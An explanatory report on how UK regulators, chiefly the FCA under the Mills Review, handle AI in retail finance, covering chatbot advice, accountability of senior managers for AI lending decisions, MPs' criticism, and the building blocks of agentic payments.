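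Part 1 covers market power. The CMA can designate a company that has substantial and entrenched market power in a digital activity, and then impose requirements on how it behaves. It must investigate before designating a company, which can take nine months. In October 2025 the CMA designated Google in general search, including the AI Overviews that appear above search results but not the Gemini assistant. The designation therefore allowed the CMA to set requirements for how Google ranks and presents results in AI Overviews, but not for Gemini or ChatGPT.

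The consumer provisions are in Parts 3 and 4. Part 4 prohibits unfair commercial practices, such as giving consumers false information or hiding something they need to know before they buy. Since April 2025, Part 3 has allowed the CMA to decide that a business has broken consumer law without going to court first. The CMA can then fine the business up to 10% of its worldwide turnover and order it to compensate consumers.

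The CMA would have a promising case if the fund's manager had paid for the recommendation in the example and the chatbot had concealed the payment, or if the provider had advertised its chatbot as a safe substitute for a financial adviser. The case would be much weaker if the recommendation were merely poor, because a poor recommendation is not necessarily misleading. The CMA would also be unlikely to open an investigation over one user's £2,000, since it would be looking for a practice that affected many people.

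The FCA can already ask a court to stop some breaches of consumer law. If it had the CMA's direct powers under Part 3, it could decide such cases itself and apply its knowledge of financial products. If it also had powers under Part 1, it might be able to require a designated company to ignore commission when ranking funds. Neither set of powers would create a duty to recommend only suitable investments, so both would work better against hidden payments and abuse of market power than against honest mistakes.

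Two regulators with the same powers over the same chatbot could also give its provider conflicting instructions. Mills's more modest proposal is for the FCA to strengthen its cooperation with the CMA, which would need no legislation and would show whether the existing powers are inadequate. It seems sensible to try this first.

Mills also asks for stronger powers under the critical third parties regime, which covers suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system. Those powers concern the services suppliers provide to firms, so they would not help a user who received bad advice directly from a chatbot.

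### A free public-interest service

The Review's seventh recommendation would leave the legal boundary unchanged. Mills suggests that the FCA bring together the organisations needed to develop a free AI service, which would give people another source of reliable information and guidance on money. The Money and Pensions Service, the public body that already provides free guidance, could run it. The Treasury, regulated firms, consumer groups, debt advisers and the Ombudsman would also be involved.

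Mills leaves the design open. The partners could put existing services behind a single interface, commission an outside company, or let the industry build something under public-interest governance. He also mentions a "sovereign-style" service, by which he seems to mean one under national control. The service would direct people to debt advice, pensions guidance, help with complaints and information about scams. He thinks the FCA might be able to act alone, depending on its resources and how it interprets its powers, but he expects a partnership to work better.

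His main concern is that the people who most need help could be the least able to get it, because the most capable models may end up behind subscriptions or tied to companies with products to sell. The law already requires the FCA to have regard to consumers' need for timely and accurate information and advice. Mills balances this need against the principle that people remain responsible for their own decisions.

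If the user with £10,000 asked this service, it would probably explain why money needed within a year should not go into a risky fund, and how to find a regulated adviser. That guidance would have been enough to avoid the loss. The service would be unlikely to name a fund, because Mills describes it as offering information, guidance and support. But the service would not change the AI provider's position, and anyone who preferred to ask ChatGPT would have no more protection than before.

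The recommendation therefore depends on whether people would use the service. Free public guidance already exists, but millions of people ask general-purpose chatbots anyway because they are familiar and will answer almost anything. An official service would also have to be more cautious than its competitors. If it gave a wrong answer about a pension, people might be more likely to trust it because of its public backing, and someone would have to be responsible for their losses. Mills sets no budget and leaves the partners to work out who would pay.

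A public service might do more good by supplying information to other apps than by competing with them. If the Money and Pensions Service kept current tax rates and details of official services in a form that any AI tool could use, ChatGPT and Gemini might make fewer of the factual mistakes that Which? found. This would cost less than building a rival, and people would not have to change their habits. It would not help with questions of judgement, such as whether a fund suits a particular person.

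### How other jurisdictions treat AI investment help

An annex to the Review compares eight jurisdictions' approaches to AI. Mills classes the EU's approach as prescriptive for high-risk systems, the US's as decentralised, and Australia's as voluntary, and he expects no international consensus on regulating AI by 2030. These labels describe rules about AI in general, but whether a chatbot needs a licence to recommend a fund depends mostly on each jurisdiction's older law on financial advice.

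**European Union.** The AI Act adds obligations for high-risk uses, and Mills cites credit scoring and some insurance underwriting as financial examples. The Act's list of these uses does not include investment recommendations. The more relevant law is the Markets in Financial Instruments Directive (MiFID II), which defines investment advice as a personal recommendation about a transaction in a financial instrument. Recommending a fund based on someone's bank statements could meet that definition, but giving every reader the same list of favourite funds would not. The EU test is therefore narrower than the British one for an unauthorised provider. Like the FCA, the European Securities and Markets Authority has so far relied on persuasion. In 2025 it warned retail investors about using public AI tools to choose investments.

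In the United States, the Investment Advisers Act of 1940 covers anyone in the business of advising others about securities for compensation. It excludes genuine publications of general and regular circulation. In *Lowe v. SEC* (1985), the Supreme Court applied this exclusion to investment newsletters, largely because their advice was impersonal. That reasoning would be hard to apply to a chatbot that bases its answers on a user's own accounts. The chatbot's provider might do better to argue that it receives no compensation for the advice, although that would be harder if the user paid for a subscription. American regulators may face these questions before the FCA does, because OpenAI introduced its feature for connecting financial accounts in the United States first.

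Australia has voluntary guidance on AI, but its licensing law for financial advice is broad. It covers recommendations and opinions intended to influence someone's decision about a financial product, whether or not they take account of the person's circumstances. Bank deposits count as financial products, so a business that recommends a particular savings account may be giving advice that needs a licence. The regulator could test that argument against an AI provider under existing law, whereas in the UK the Treasury would have to legislate first.

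## The policy of no AI-specific rules and MPs' criticism of it

Unlike the EU, which has a law written for AI, the FCA has no AI-specific rules, even for the firms it fully supervises. It settled on this policy well before the Mills Review. In January 2026 a committee of MPs said the approach of the UK's financial regulators was exposing the public to potential serious harm. Much of the dispute that followed was about whether firms know how to apply the existing rules.

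### What technology-neutral regulation means

The FCA calls itself a "technology-agnostic, principles-based and outcomes-focused regulator", according to Pinsent Masons' *No bespoke rules for AI, FCA re-emphasises*. Technology-agnostic, or technology-neutral, rules apply to an activity whatever tools a firm uses. Outcomes-focused rules set a result for a firm to aim at and let it choose how.

Under the Consumer Duty, a lender that uses an AI model to decide who gets a loan has to check whether its customers get good outcomes, just as it would if its staff made the decisions. A rule written for AI might instead require the lender to test the model for bias before using it, keep technical documentation and give a named employee the power to override the model. The EU's AI Act takes roughly this approach to credit scoring.

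A rule can be technology-neutral without being outcomes-based. For example, a requirement to keep loan records for six years applies to any technology but leaves the firm no choice of method. A rule can also be both AI-specific and outcomes-based, such as a ban on discriminatory results from AI credit models. The FCA's main argument against AI-specific rules, that the technology changes too fast, is a much stronger objection to prescribed methods than to AI-specific rules about outcomes.

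### The FCA's position before the Review

In 2022 the FCA and the Bank of England asked firms how existing rules applied to AI and whether those rules needed to change. Many respondents saw no regulatory barrier to adopting AI safely, although some suggested that live guidance or examples of best practice could help, according to Breeden's *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services* (2026). In 2024 the FCA published an "AI Update" that set out how its existing rules cover AI. By June 2025 it was reporting general support for its approach, according to Faegre Drinker's *AI in Financial Services* (2025).

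The FCA's chief executive, Nikhil Rathi, restated the policy at a Financial Times banking summit in early December 2025. Starling Insights' *Why AI Requires a Different Regulatory Approach* (2025) quotes his reason for avoiding AI-specific rules: "the frontier of that technology is moving every three to six months". He also promised that the FCA would not pursue firms every time something went wrong, and BCLP's *AI Regulation in Financial Services* (2025) reports that he reserved intervention for "egregious failures that are not dealt with".

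Rathi's argument is convincing for rules that name a technique. Instructions for testing a chatbot from 2023 might make little sense for an agent in 2026, and the FCA would need months to consult on a replacement. The argument gives little reason to reject, say, a duty to tell people why an AI model refused them a loan, because that duty would make sense for any model.

He also cited the EU, which he thought had moved too early (Gerace, 2025, *UK financial watchdog to hold off on AI rules, Rathi says*). The European Commission had just proposed to postpone the AI Act's rules for high-risk systems, largely because the technical standards that firms needed were not ready. The delay shows how slow detailed rules are to put into practice, but it is weak evidence that they go out of date.

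The speed of AI was one motive for the policy, and BCLP points to another, the government's wish for regulators to put growth first. Insurance Times (2026) reported in February that Rathi expected the FCA's outcomes-based approach to mean fewer rules in general. He had not softened his position by 24 June 2026, the day before the FCA Board saw Mills's draft, when he argued that AI was evolving faster than traditional regulation in *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (Rathi, 2026), a speech to an event held by the trade body techUK. Financial Planning Today's *AI forcing FCA to rethink its approach says Rathi* quotes him as saying, "Legislation will never keep up."

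### The Treasury Committee's inquiry

The House of Commons Treasury Committee is a cross-party group of MPs that scrutinises the Treasury, the Bank of England and the FCA. It can question officials and make recommendations, but cannot order anyone to carry them out. Its inquiry into AI in financial services began on 3 February 2025, according to the inquiry page, *AI in financial services* (2025). The MPs heard from financial firms, trade bodies and academics. In September 2025 they also wrote to AI providers, and they published the answers on 9 October.

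Officials from the FCA and the Bank appeared before the Treasury Committee on 15 October, and the committee's *Oral evidence* (2025) records the case for technology-neutral rules. Jonathan Hall, an external member of the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which monitors risks to financial stability, argued that such rules give firms certainty because a firm that adopts a new technology knows that the regulator's expectations have not changed. He added that being technology-agnostic did not mean being blind to technology, and that the policy could change if AI created a really new risk.

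The Committee's chair, Meg Hillier, asked whether the regulators were waiting for something to go wrong before they acted. David Geale, the FCA's executive director for payments and digital finance, replied that his supervisors would not normally examine an individual model, but could look at what a firm had designed a product to do, its controls, and what happened to customers. He said complaints, Ombudsman cases and sales trends would help show whether the results were going wrong.

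Hillier then asked about a single piece of bad data that corrupts a model. Geale said he did not think the FCA would spot it. The FCA would expect the firm to notice the wrong outcomes, correct them and trace the cause.

Complaints reveal problems slowly, because customers must first suffer harm and then recognise it. Someone wrongly refused a loan by an AI model may never suspect an error. But inspecting models would not easily solve this. Tom Mutton of the Bank said it was unrealistic to train every supervisor to interrogate an AI model, and that no approach would reduce errors to zero.

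In *Artificial intelligence in financial services*, published on 20 January 2026, MPs on the Treasury Committee accused the regulators of taking a "wait-and-see approach". They warned that consumers could face unexplained AI decisions about credit and insurance, products tailored in ways that exclude disadvantaged people, more fraud, and unregulated financial advice from tools such as ChatGPT. For the financial system, they worried about cyber-attacks, reliance on a few American technology companies, and AI trading systems that all react the same way in a crisis.

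### The recommendations and the official replies

The Committee published the replies on 16 April 2026. Wiles (2026) reports in *Regulators reject AI “wait and see” criticism* that all three bodies rejected the "wait and see" label. Their answers to the individual recommendations were more accommodating.

| Recommendation | Deadline | Reply | Accepted? |
|---|---|---|---|
| The FCA should publish practical guidance on how consumer protection rules apply to AI, and on what it expects of accountable senior managers | End of 2026 | The FCA will share examples of good practice | Partly |
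| The Bank and the FCA should run AI-specific stress tests | None | The Bank is adding AI scenarios to its wider testing | Partly |
| The Treasury should designate the major AI and cloud providers as critical third parties | End of 2026 | The Treasury expects to make "initial designation decisions" in 2026 | The timing, but not the outcome |
| The Financial Policy Committee should monitor progress on designation and, if necessary, formally recommend action to the Treasury | None | It will keep monitoring | The monitoring only |

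The FCA's answer on guidance was the least direct. Computer Weekly's *Finance regulators to address AI risks* quotes the FCA as saying that its approach "has steered away from traditional methods of rules and guidance" because AI demanded it. This goes further than Rathi's argument in December, which was about rules. Guidance is easier to revise than rules, so the speed of change is a weaker reason to avoid it. The FCA agreed to share examples of good practice, but these may not cover everything the MPs asked about, such as how much checking a senior manager must do before approving an AI system.

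A stress test assesses how banks or markets would cope with a hypothetical shock. Breeden agreed that such tests are valuable for AI. The Bank was already analysing scenarios for AI investment and adoption, including a sharp fall in the value of AI companies, and was working to include AI in tests of cyber-attacks and operational failures. It was also developing simulations with other countries' authorities to see when AI trading agents might start to herd (all buy or sell together). The Bank accepted the purpose of the recommendation but did not promise a separate AI stress test.

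Regulators can use their powers under the critical third parties regime only after the Treasury has designated a supplier. The MPs could not see why the Treasury had not designated any suppliers more than a year after the regime began. Lucy Rigby, the economic secretary to the Treasury, replied that officials were gathering evidence about several possible designations. She promised decisions within the year, in line with the Committee's deadline, but did not commit to designating every major provider. Hillier said she was "perplexed at the apparent inertia" of the Treasury, but acknowledged that the Bank was "grasping the nettle to some extent".

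Breeden had a fair case against the MPs' charge of waiting. In 2023 the Bank had issued principles for managing the risks of banks' models, partly with AI in mind, and supervisors can hold banks to them. But most of the other work described in her letter consists of surveys, roundtables, working groups and analysis. She wrote that financial firms did not yet seem to be using advanced AI in ways that threatened the whole system, that the risk could grow rapidly, and that the Bank would act "when justified". The Bank was not idle, but its policy of watching closely and acting once there is a reason is fairly close to what the MPs had described.

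The replies offered little on chatbots outside regulation. The FCA told the Committee that its rules on conduct, governance and consumer protection already brought AI within its perimeter, but those rules bind only authorised firms. Regulation Tomorrow's *TSC publishes regulator responses to its report on AI in financial services* (2026) notes that the FCA also welcomed the government's plan to bring AI chatbots under the Online Safety Act. That Act mainly deals with illegal content and the protection of children, so it may help against fraud but is not designed to deal with unintentional errors about tax.

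### Whether the Review was a response to the MPs

The FCA opened the Review's engagement paper on 26 January 2026, six days after the Committee's report. The report itself could not have prompted the Review, because Mills had started work in late 2025. Computer Weekly's statement that the announcement "quickly followed" the MPs' warning could suggest otherwise.

The inquiry may still have influenced the FCA. It had been running for most of a year when the Mills Review began, and MPs had questioned two senior FCA officials in October. No published document shows that the inquiry prompted the Board to commission the Review or affected when it was launched.

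The two projects also had different purposes. The MPs wanted practical guidance within the year. Two days after the launch, Mills (2026) said in a speech, *The FCA's long term review into AI and retail financial services*, that the Review would study longer-term effects and report to the Board in the summer. The Review did not begin as an answer to the MPs' report, but by April the FCA was citing it in its reply to the Committee as work that would improve its evidence.

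### Freedom to innovate or uncertainty

The FCA argues that firms can innovate more freely without AI-specific rules. The Stack's *Is regulatory opacity chilling AI adoption in financial services* reports that the Committee thought firms had "little practical clarity" about how the current rules applied. Such firms may avoid useful applications of AI, or unknowingly break the rules with harmful ones.

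A survey by the Bank and the FCA published in November 2024 found that 75% of firms already used AI, and Rathi put the figure at more than 80% in June 2026. These figures seem to support the FCA's position, since unclear rules have evidently not stopped most firms from using AI. But Mutton told the MPs that firms rated roughly 70% of their uses as low-impact, so the figures are weaker evidence of firms' willingness to use AI for decisions that matter to customers.

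Unclear rules are only one possible reason for this caution. Mutton said that in the same survey only 34% of managements felt they fully understood the models they were using, and a bank that does not understand a model has good reason to keep it out of lending decisions. Geale said firms were moving cautiously because under the Senior Managers Regime "somebody is on the hook", which he saw as the system working properly. However, personally accountable managers have most to fear when nobody has explained what a broadly worded standard requires, so accountability may make any uncertainty a stronger deterrent.

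Demand for the FCA's testing schemes is just as hard to interpret. Jessica Rusu told the Committee that 132 firms had applied to experiment with AI in the FCA's "supercharged sandbox" in 2025, and about 50 had applied to test AI products in live use. They may have applied because they were eager to innovate or because they wanted the regulator's reassurance first. They are a tiny share of the roughly 40,000 firms the FCA regulates.

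Firms' stated preferences are better evidence than these figures. At the Bank's roundtables in late 2025, banks and insurers expressed support for its existing framework. The PFS, a professional body for financial advisers, welcomed the MPs' report but argued that good governance could deal with the risks without AI-specific regulation. Respondents to the Review told Mills much the same and asked for clarity about the existing rules.

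This finding supports the FCA's position on rules and the MPs' position on guidance. The two are compatible, since the Committee's main recommendations did not include a new set of AI rules. The worked examples in the FCA's perimeter guidance also show that technology-neutral law can come with detailed explanation. The finding shows that firms would like less uncertainty, but not that uncertainty has held them back.

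The remaining disagreement is about how the FCA should provide this clarity. The Review wants the framework to adapt in a "disciplined and progressive" way (Freshfields, 2026). Mills expects the FCA to explain its rules regularly through supervision, enforcement, authorisation and its AI Lab, which is closer to the FCA's preference than to the single comprehensive document that the MPs requested. This approach lets advice change with the technology and makes firms less likely to treat an old example as a checklist. But much of what a supervisor tells a firm is private, and a small lender that never applies to the AI Lab would learn nothing from it unless the FCA published the answers.

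## Accountability and customer outcomes when AI takes over decisions

Firms need this clarity because Mills recommends no new AI-specific rules. He thinks the present framework can adapt, and in his foreword he warns against rushing to write rules. According to the law firm HSF Kramer, the Review describes the framework as a "credible foundation for an AI-enabled financial system". The two parts that matter most here are the Senior Managers Regime, which determines who in a firm has to answer for what its AI does, and the Consumer Duty, which determines what the firm owes its customers.

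As with the rest of the framework, Mills expects the difficulties to grow once the AI acts and people only approve or observe. Both regimes still apply then, but firms will find it harder to show that they have complied.

### How much autonomy firms allow

AI adoption among UK financial firms has risen to 86%, from 75% in 2024 and 58% in 2022. The latest figure is from the Bank of England's fourth survey with the FCA, *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026), published on 26 October, as reported in Jakubowski's *UK financial firms hold back on autonomous AI trading despite 86% adoption* (2026). The 2022 figure is from the Bank's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2024).

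These figures probably overstate adoption across the whole industry. The UK government's *Financial Services AI Adoption Plan* cites a survey from early 2025 in which only 21% of firms in finance and real estate had adopted AI. That category includes estate agents, and large firms adopt AI much more often than small ones. The Bank's survey is also small and self-reported. About 100 firms completed it, according to *英国央行调查：80%金融机构已用AI智能体，仅2%赋予高自主权* (2026), an article on the Chinese news site 凤凰网 (Phoenix) that relays a Financial Times report. In samples of that size, a rise of 11 points is barely larger than chance might produce.

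According to the same report, 80% of the firms had deployed AI agents, but only 2%, or about two firms, gave them a high degree of autonomy. Mills's conclusion that the framework is sound therefore rests on experience at the levels where he expects little trouble, since hardly anyone has yet tested the framework at the observer level.

### The Senior Managers Regime

Parliament created the regime after the 2008 financial crisis, when regulators had struggled to hold individual bankers responsible for failures at their banks. It has applied to banks since 2016 and to most other authorised firms since 2019. Senior managers need the regulator's approval to take up the role, and each has a statement of responsibilities that sets out which parts of the business they answer for.

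If the firm breaks a rule in one of those areas, the FCA can fine or ban the manager, but only if it can show that they did not take "reasonable steps" to prevent or stop the breach, meaning the steps a regulator could reasonably expect from someone in that position. A separate conduct rule requires senior managers to delegate only to an appropriate person and to oversee that person's work. An AI system is not a person, so a manager who hands it a task still needs a human to be responsible for supervising the system.

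The law firm Addleshaw Goddard says it can be hard to tell which senior manager is responsible, because several people may approve an AI tool, introduce it and oversee its performance. The regulators told the Treasury Committee that firms do not need a dedicated senior manager for AI. Addleshaw Goddard expects attention in many firms to fall on the chief operations function, which usually covers technology. That function is a more natural choice for a system failure than for a lending model, because the head of operations may know that the software is running without knowing whether its loans are affordable. Smaller firms often do not have this function.

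### The Consumer Duty

The Consumer Duty took effect in July 2023 for products then on sale. It requires firms to act in good faith, avoid causing foreseeable harm, and help customers pursue their financial objectives. The Duty also sets four outcomes, and Mills expects AI to complicate each of them.

| Outcome | What the firm must do | Where Mills expects difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Products and services | Design products that meet the needs of the customers they are for | Models may repeat historic bias, so results may be unfair to some groups |
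| Price and value | Charge a price that is fair for what the customer gets | A personalised price may simply charge some people more for nothing extra |
| Consumer understanding | Give customers information they can use to make good decisions | When every customer sees something different, it is hard to show that they understood it |
| Consumer support | Help customers use the product, complain or leave | Complex or sensitive cases may still need a human |

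He adds two problems that apply across the table at the highest levels of autonomy. An AI may make thousands of small decisions based on a single consent, and customers may lose money before they notice anything is wrong.

The Duty requires firms to monitor these outcomes and act on what they find. The FCA gave an example of good monitoring on 27 July 2026, three weeks after the Review, in findings from a survey of 56 firms. *FCA Points to Account Closures and Affiliate Cuts* (Chmiel, 2026) reports that the FCA praised a provider of high-risk products for closing the accounts of customers who had borrowed money to trade. The findings are not about AI, but the standard they suggest is demanding for an automated system, because the provider had to notice a harmful pattern and then give up business because of it.

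### A lender at five levels of autonomy

Suppose a lender uses AI to assess whether applicants for a £5,000 personal loan can afford the repayments. FCA rules already require a reasonable assessment of this, whether a person or an AI carries it out. The table sets out what the senior manager responsible for lending would need to be able to show at each level of Mills's autonomy spectrum. In the first column, "human" means the lender's employee.

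| Human's role | What the AI does | What the manager must be able to show |
|---|---|---|
| Operator | Adds up income and spending from bank statements on request | The totals are accurate, and staff know the common errors |
| Collaborator | Points out missing bills or irregular income while the underwriter works on the file | Staff know what the AI tends to miss and check it themselves |
| Consultant | Recommends lending or refusing, with reasons | Underwriters sometimes disagree and record why, and the recommendations are sound for different groups of applicants |
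| Approver | Prepares the decision and the loan agreement for sign-off | Reviewers have the time, information and authority to say no, and they catch errors |
| Observer | Decides and lends within limits that the firm has set | The limits are justified, monitoring finds harm quickly, and someone can stop the system and compensate borrowers |

At the first three levels, most of the evidence is in the borrower's file, which names an underwriter who can explain why the loan looked affordable. At the approver level, the file may show only that somebody clicked a button. At the observer level, the manager has to rely on statistics about the system as a whole. Low arrears across 10,000 loans are good evidence that the model works on average, but they do not show that it treated a particular applicant properly.

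Lending also exposes a weakness in the spectrum, because the manager's difficulty comes at least as much from models that nobody can fully explain, or that keep changing, as from the absence of a human. Lenders have used automated scorecards for decades, and many online applications never reach a person, so both regimes have covered decisions at the observer level from the start. A traditional scorecard gives fixed weights to a limited number of facts, and the lender can recalculate any refusal by hand. A large AI model may process the applicant's whole bank statement, and the reasons it generates may not reflect how it reached its answer.

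### When the model changes or reviewers approve everything

Suppose the lender tested its model on 2,000 past applications in March, and the supplier replaced it with a new version in June. The March results no longer describe the system making the decisions. The manager could have staff run the same applications through the new version. If it reaches a different decision on 60 of them, or 3%, roughly 1,500 of the lender's 50,000 applicants a year would get a different answer.

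The overall approval rate might not change, because new approvals and new refusals can cancel out. Someone has to read the 60 cases to find out, for instance, whether the new version refuses more people with irregular earnings. To do this in time, the lender needs a contract that gives it notice of changes and lets it keep the old version while it tests the new one. The test shows only that decisions have changed, and the lender may need months of repayment records to learn which version was right. A model can also become less accurate without any update if rents rise and its estimates of living costs stay the same.

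Human review can also fail unnoticed. A reviewer who receives 300 files in a 7.5-hour working day has 90 seconds for each. If reviewers approve 99.9% of the AI's decisions, this could mean that the AI is very accurate or that the reviewers have stopped reading the files. The manager could test this by slipping in files with deliberate errors, such as a transfer between the applicant's own accounts that the AI has counted as salary. If reviewers miss most of the errors, the lender is in practice operating at the observer level, probably without the monitoring that level needs.

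The same can happen one level earlier, at the consultant level. An underwriter who accepts every recommendation is in effect an approver, so Mills's reassurance about that level holds only if people really decide. Data protection law similarly treats a significant decision as solely automated unless a human was meaningfully involved, and it gives the person affected a right to contest such a decision.

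### Clearer expectations and a laboratory for models

Mills's third and fourth recommendations address these difficulties. In the third, he asks the FCA to monitor autonomy, clarify how the two regimes apply, and help model risk management evolve. Model risk management means keeping a record of a firm's models, testing them, and having someone independent challenge the results.

The Bank of England's 2023 principles for banks' models cover this work. Crowdfund Insider's *Bank of England and PRA Set Out Roadmap for Responsible AI Adoption* (2026) reports that the Bank planned to refine them during 2026. The principles formally apply only to banks with permission to use their own models to calculate capital, so they do not cover the lender in the example if it is not a bank, although its borrowers face the same risks. Mills's recommendation could do the most good at firms like this. The problem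 for banks is that they answer to two regulators whose coordination on AI, according to Addleshaw Goddard, is improving but still incomplete.

The fourth recommendation concerns the FCA's AI Lab, which runs a sandbox for early trials and the AI Live Testing scheme for products ready for real customers. MoneyAge's *FCA launches AI testing initiative* reports that the products in live testing include tools for resolving debts, giving financial advice and handling complaints, and that the company Advai provides technical support. The Lab also collects examples of good and poor practice from firms through an online survey.

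Mills wants the Lab to develop the ability to assess models itself, so that the FCA would not have to rely on what firms and suppliers say about them. He says explicitly that this should not become a certification function. There are good reasons for that limit, since a model that answers questions about opening hours well may be unsuitable for assessing affordability. A manager could also point to the certificate when something went wrong, and the FCA would then share the blame for a system it did not run.

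The main doubt about the live-testing scheme is its scale. In its feedback on the scheme, the FCA (2025) planned two groups of roughly five to ten firms each, which is at most about 20 firms, or one in 2,000 of those it regulates. Testing was due to begin in October 2025, and the FCA promised an evaluation report after about 12 months. That report would be the scheme's main benefit to the other firms.

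### What the FCA has told firms since July

The FCA published its promised examples, *AI in financial services: good practice and areas for improvement*, on 19 October 2026 and updated the page on 1 December. It drew them from its supervision, contact with industry and the AI Lab. In LawFuel's *Law & AI* (2026), the law firm Latham & Watkins identifies three areas of focus: the Consumer Duty and vulnerable customers, governance and accountability, and operational resilience (a firm's ability to keep its services running when something fails).

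*Data Quality for AI Governance* (Wraight, 2026) summarises the problems the FCA found as weak oversight, unclear accountability and gaps in monitoring, and reports that governance was lagging behind the use of AI. *FCA guidance warns about 'overreliance' on AI providers* (O'Hanlon, 2026) highlights the risk that firms depend too much on the companies that supply their models. Firms told Mills they were satisfied with the Senior Managers Regime, but these findings suggest they may still not know who is accountable for their AI. That would be a failure to apply the regime, and would not by itself show that its rules are wrong.

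The examples create no new legal duties, and a firm does not break a rule merely by working differently. In practice, they will probably matter more than their legal status suggests. Ropes & Gray (2026), another law firm, predicted before publication that the FCA's idea of good practice would influence the questions supervisors ask. Latham & Watkins advises firms to compare each use of AI with the examples, be ready to show how they meet the FCA's expectations, and keep their approach under review. Law360's *FCA Poised To Crack Down On Industry-Wide AI Failings* reports that lawyers expect supervision and enforcement over failings that the FCA detected at more than 200 firms.

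In its submission to the Review, the industry body TheCityUK wrote that some members wanted non-binding examples for particular uses of AI, while others feared that these would become rules in practice. The risk is real, but firms without examples have to guess what supervisors want, which leaves them little freer. Cormac Bradley of the consultancy Broadstone, quoted in Actuarial Post's *FCA paper highlights that AI is not a regulatory free pass*, sensibly argues that controls should differ between uses, with particular care over decisions that could have serious financial consequences for customers.

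The October paper met the Treasury Committee's end-of-2026 deadline, but it may not have answered the MPs' question about senior managers. A month later, Rundle (2026) argued in *BCLP lawyer David Rundle: AI exposes senior management accountability gap* that the paper did little to clarify what the regulator expects. Rundle advises firms and has reason to want more detail. Still, a manager cannot learn from examples of other firms' good practice how much checking would be enough in a different case.

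In September the FCA reported on how firms use the most capable models in cyber-security. Regulation Tomorrow (2026) notes that the firms' safeguards included limits on what a model may do and human approval for riskier actions, and that senior leaders may need a clearer view of how these models affect risk. Human approval here resembles the approver level in the lending example, but it is reserved for the riskier actions, which is one way to avoid leaving a reviewer 90 seconds a file. The FCA's statement on agentic AI followed on 24 November. *FCA emphasises 'consumer transparency' in AI expectations* (O'Hanlon, 2026) reports that the statement warned firms that they must communicate transparently.

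### Whether a manager can answer for decisions nobody made

Some critics doubt that personal accountability makes sense for a system that acts by itself. Punishing a manager for a refusal that no one at the lender made or could have predicted seems unfair. But if the manager can escape punishment by producing a policy document and test results, accountability seems empty, because nobody answers for the harm to the borrower. Lawyers raised the concern about unfairness before the Review had properly begun. Davidson (2026), in *FCA Urged To Clarify AI Rules For Senior Managers*, reported their calls for the FCA to fill gaps that could leave managers "on the hook" for AI failings.

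Mills replies that guidance and better assurance tools can close the gap. Guidance sets out which steps count as reasonable for managers to take, and assurance tools, which test and monitor models, let managers take those steps and prove that they did.

The reply answers the charge of unfairness fairly well. Senior managers have always answered for decisions they did not make. The head of lending at a large bank, for example, never sees most of its loans. The legal test is whether managers took reasonable steps, and they still control the choices relevant to that test: whether to use the model, how much autonomy to give it, what limits to set and when to switch it off. A manager who knows what the FCA expects of those choices has little reason to complain. Rundle's criticism suggests that the FCA has not yet explained its expectations well enough.

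The charge of emptiness is harder to answer, because the answer depends on tools that many firms do not have. In the Bank's survey, only 24% of firms said they had a deep understanding of the AI systems they get from third parties, and 81% relied mainly on the supplier's assurances. A case from before the current wave of AI suggests that such assurances may not be enough. In 2023 the Prudential Regulation Authority fined Carlos Abarca, a former chief information officer of the bank TSB, £81,620 over a failed computer migration that had locked customers out of their accounts. The supplier had given assurances that it was ready, but Abarca had not done enough to establish that this was true.

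The TSB case shows that the regime can be enforced against a manager who relies too readily on a supplier. But in that case, investigators could establish afterwards what a competent manager should have asked. When nobody can explain a model, there may be no question that would have revealed the fault, and borrowers could be harmed even if the manager took every available step.

Better tools may solve this in time. Until they do, the FCA would have to add to Mills's reply that a manager who cannot get good evidence about a model should not let it decide alone. The lender would then keep the AI at the consultant level, with underwriters who have time to disagree. This would cost money and slow down some useful automation, but managers would have to treat a lack of evidence as a reason for caution and could not use it as an excuse. The FCA would not need an AI-specific rule, because it could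 explain this requirement as part of what "reasonable steps" already means.

A lender is responsible for an unaffordable loan, and for any compensation due to the borrower, whether or not one of its managers was at fault. The borrower can complain to the Financial Ombudsman Service without knowing how the AI model works.

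## AI agents that act for customers

If a lender's AI treats a borrower badly, the borrower can at least complain to a regulated lender. Responsibility is harder to establish when the AI acts for the customer, because a technology company may have supplied it and the banks it deals with may not have helped choose or test it.

When a chatbot only answers questions, the user still has to make a decision before any money moves, but an agent can remove that step. Mills observes that retail finance assumes the customer starts a transaction, the firm checks who they are, and the transaction goes through, in that order. With an agent, the customer sets goals and limits first, and the agent may act weeks later at several firms. A firm that receives an instruction then needs to know whether it falls within authority that the customer gave earlier and has not withdrawn, which a correct password does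 not establish.

*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA is mainly concerned about agents that start transactions, move money, arrange borrowing or make investment decisions "at speed and scale".

### Agentic payments and agentic finance

An agentic payment is one that an AI agent starts or completes on someone's behalf. In Mills's example, a user asks an agent to find a train from London to Cardiff that evening and book a standard ticket. The agent checks the user's diary, works out which train they can catch, and pays using permissions they have already granted.

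Agentic finance includes such payments and the searching, recommending and deciding that come before them. An agent might watch someone's savings rates, switch their insurer, manage their investments, plan their debt repayments or pursue a claim.

Payment companies are working mostly on the narrower problem. Their spending limits, agent identifiers and transaction records can show that a customer permitted a payment, but not that the customer bought the right thing. A £100 limit protects a rail passenger fairly well, because the worst result is a wasted ticket, but a £20,000 limit on transfers between a saver's own accounts doesn't ensure that the new account suits them.

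### The six building blocks

Mills lists six things that agentic finance needs, and finds gaps in all of them.

| Building block | What an agent or firm needs | What is missing in the UK |
|---|---|---|
| Data | The customer's goals, current facts about products and the customer's finances, and a record of results | Customers' data is scattered across providers, and no complete product catalogue exists in a form that software can read |
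| Identity | Proof of who the customer is and which agent is acting for them | A definition of agent identity, and a register of the companies that operate agents |
| Authority | Consent with clear limits, which the customer can withdraw and a firm can check immediately | A standard way to delegate a range of financial tasks |
| Payment | A way to pay without fresh approval each time | Payment rules that allow for an approver who is not human |
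| Liability | Agreement on who bears which losses | A clear allocation when a third party's agent causes the loss |
| Audit | A record of what the agent did, on what authority and with what result | Common standards for these records, which regulators could also use |

The customer's goals may be the hardest data to get right. People rarely state all of them, and an agent can pursue the wrong goal very efficiently. Product data is more of a technical problem. Open banking already lets customers share data from their payment accounts with apps they trust, and open finance would extend this to a much wider range of products (Panayi, *FCA unveils open finance vision including 'tailored financial advice' help*).

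Banks could also connect to agents voluntarily through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard that lets AI systems use outside data and tools. Mills warns that a bank could comply with such a standard while revealing as little as possible. Compulsory sharing is also risky, because large technology companies may be best placed to exploit the data. The French bank Crédit Mutuel has called the EU's proposed law on financial data a Trojan horse for big tech.

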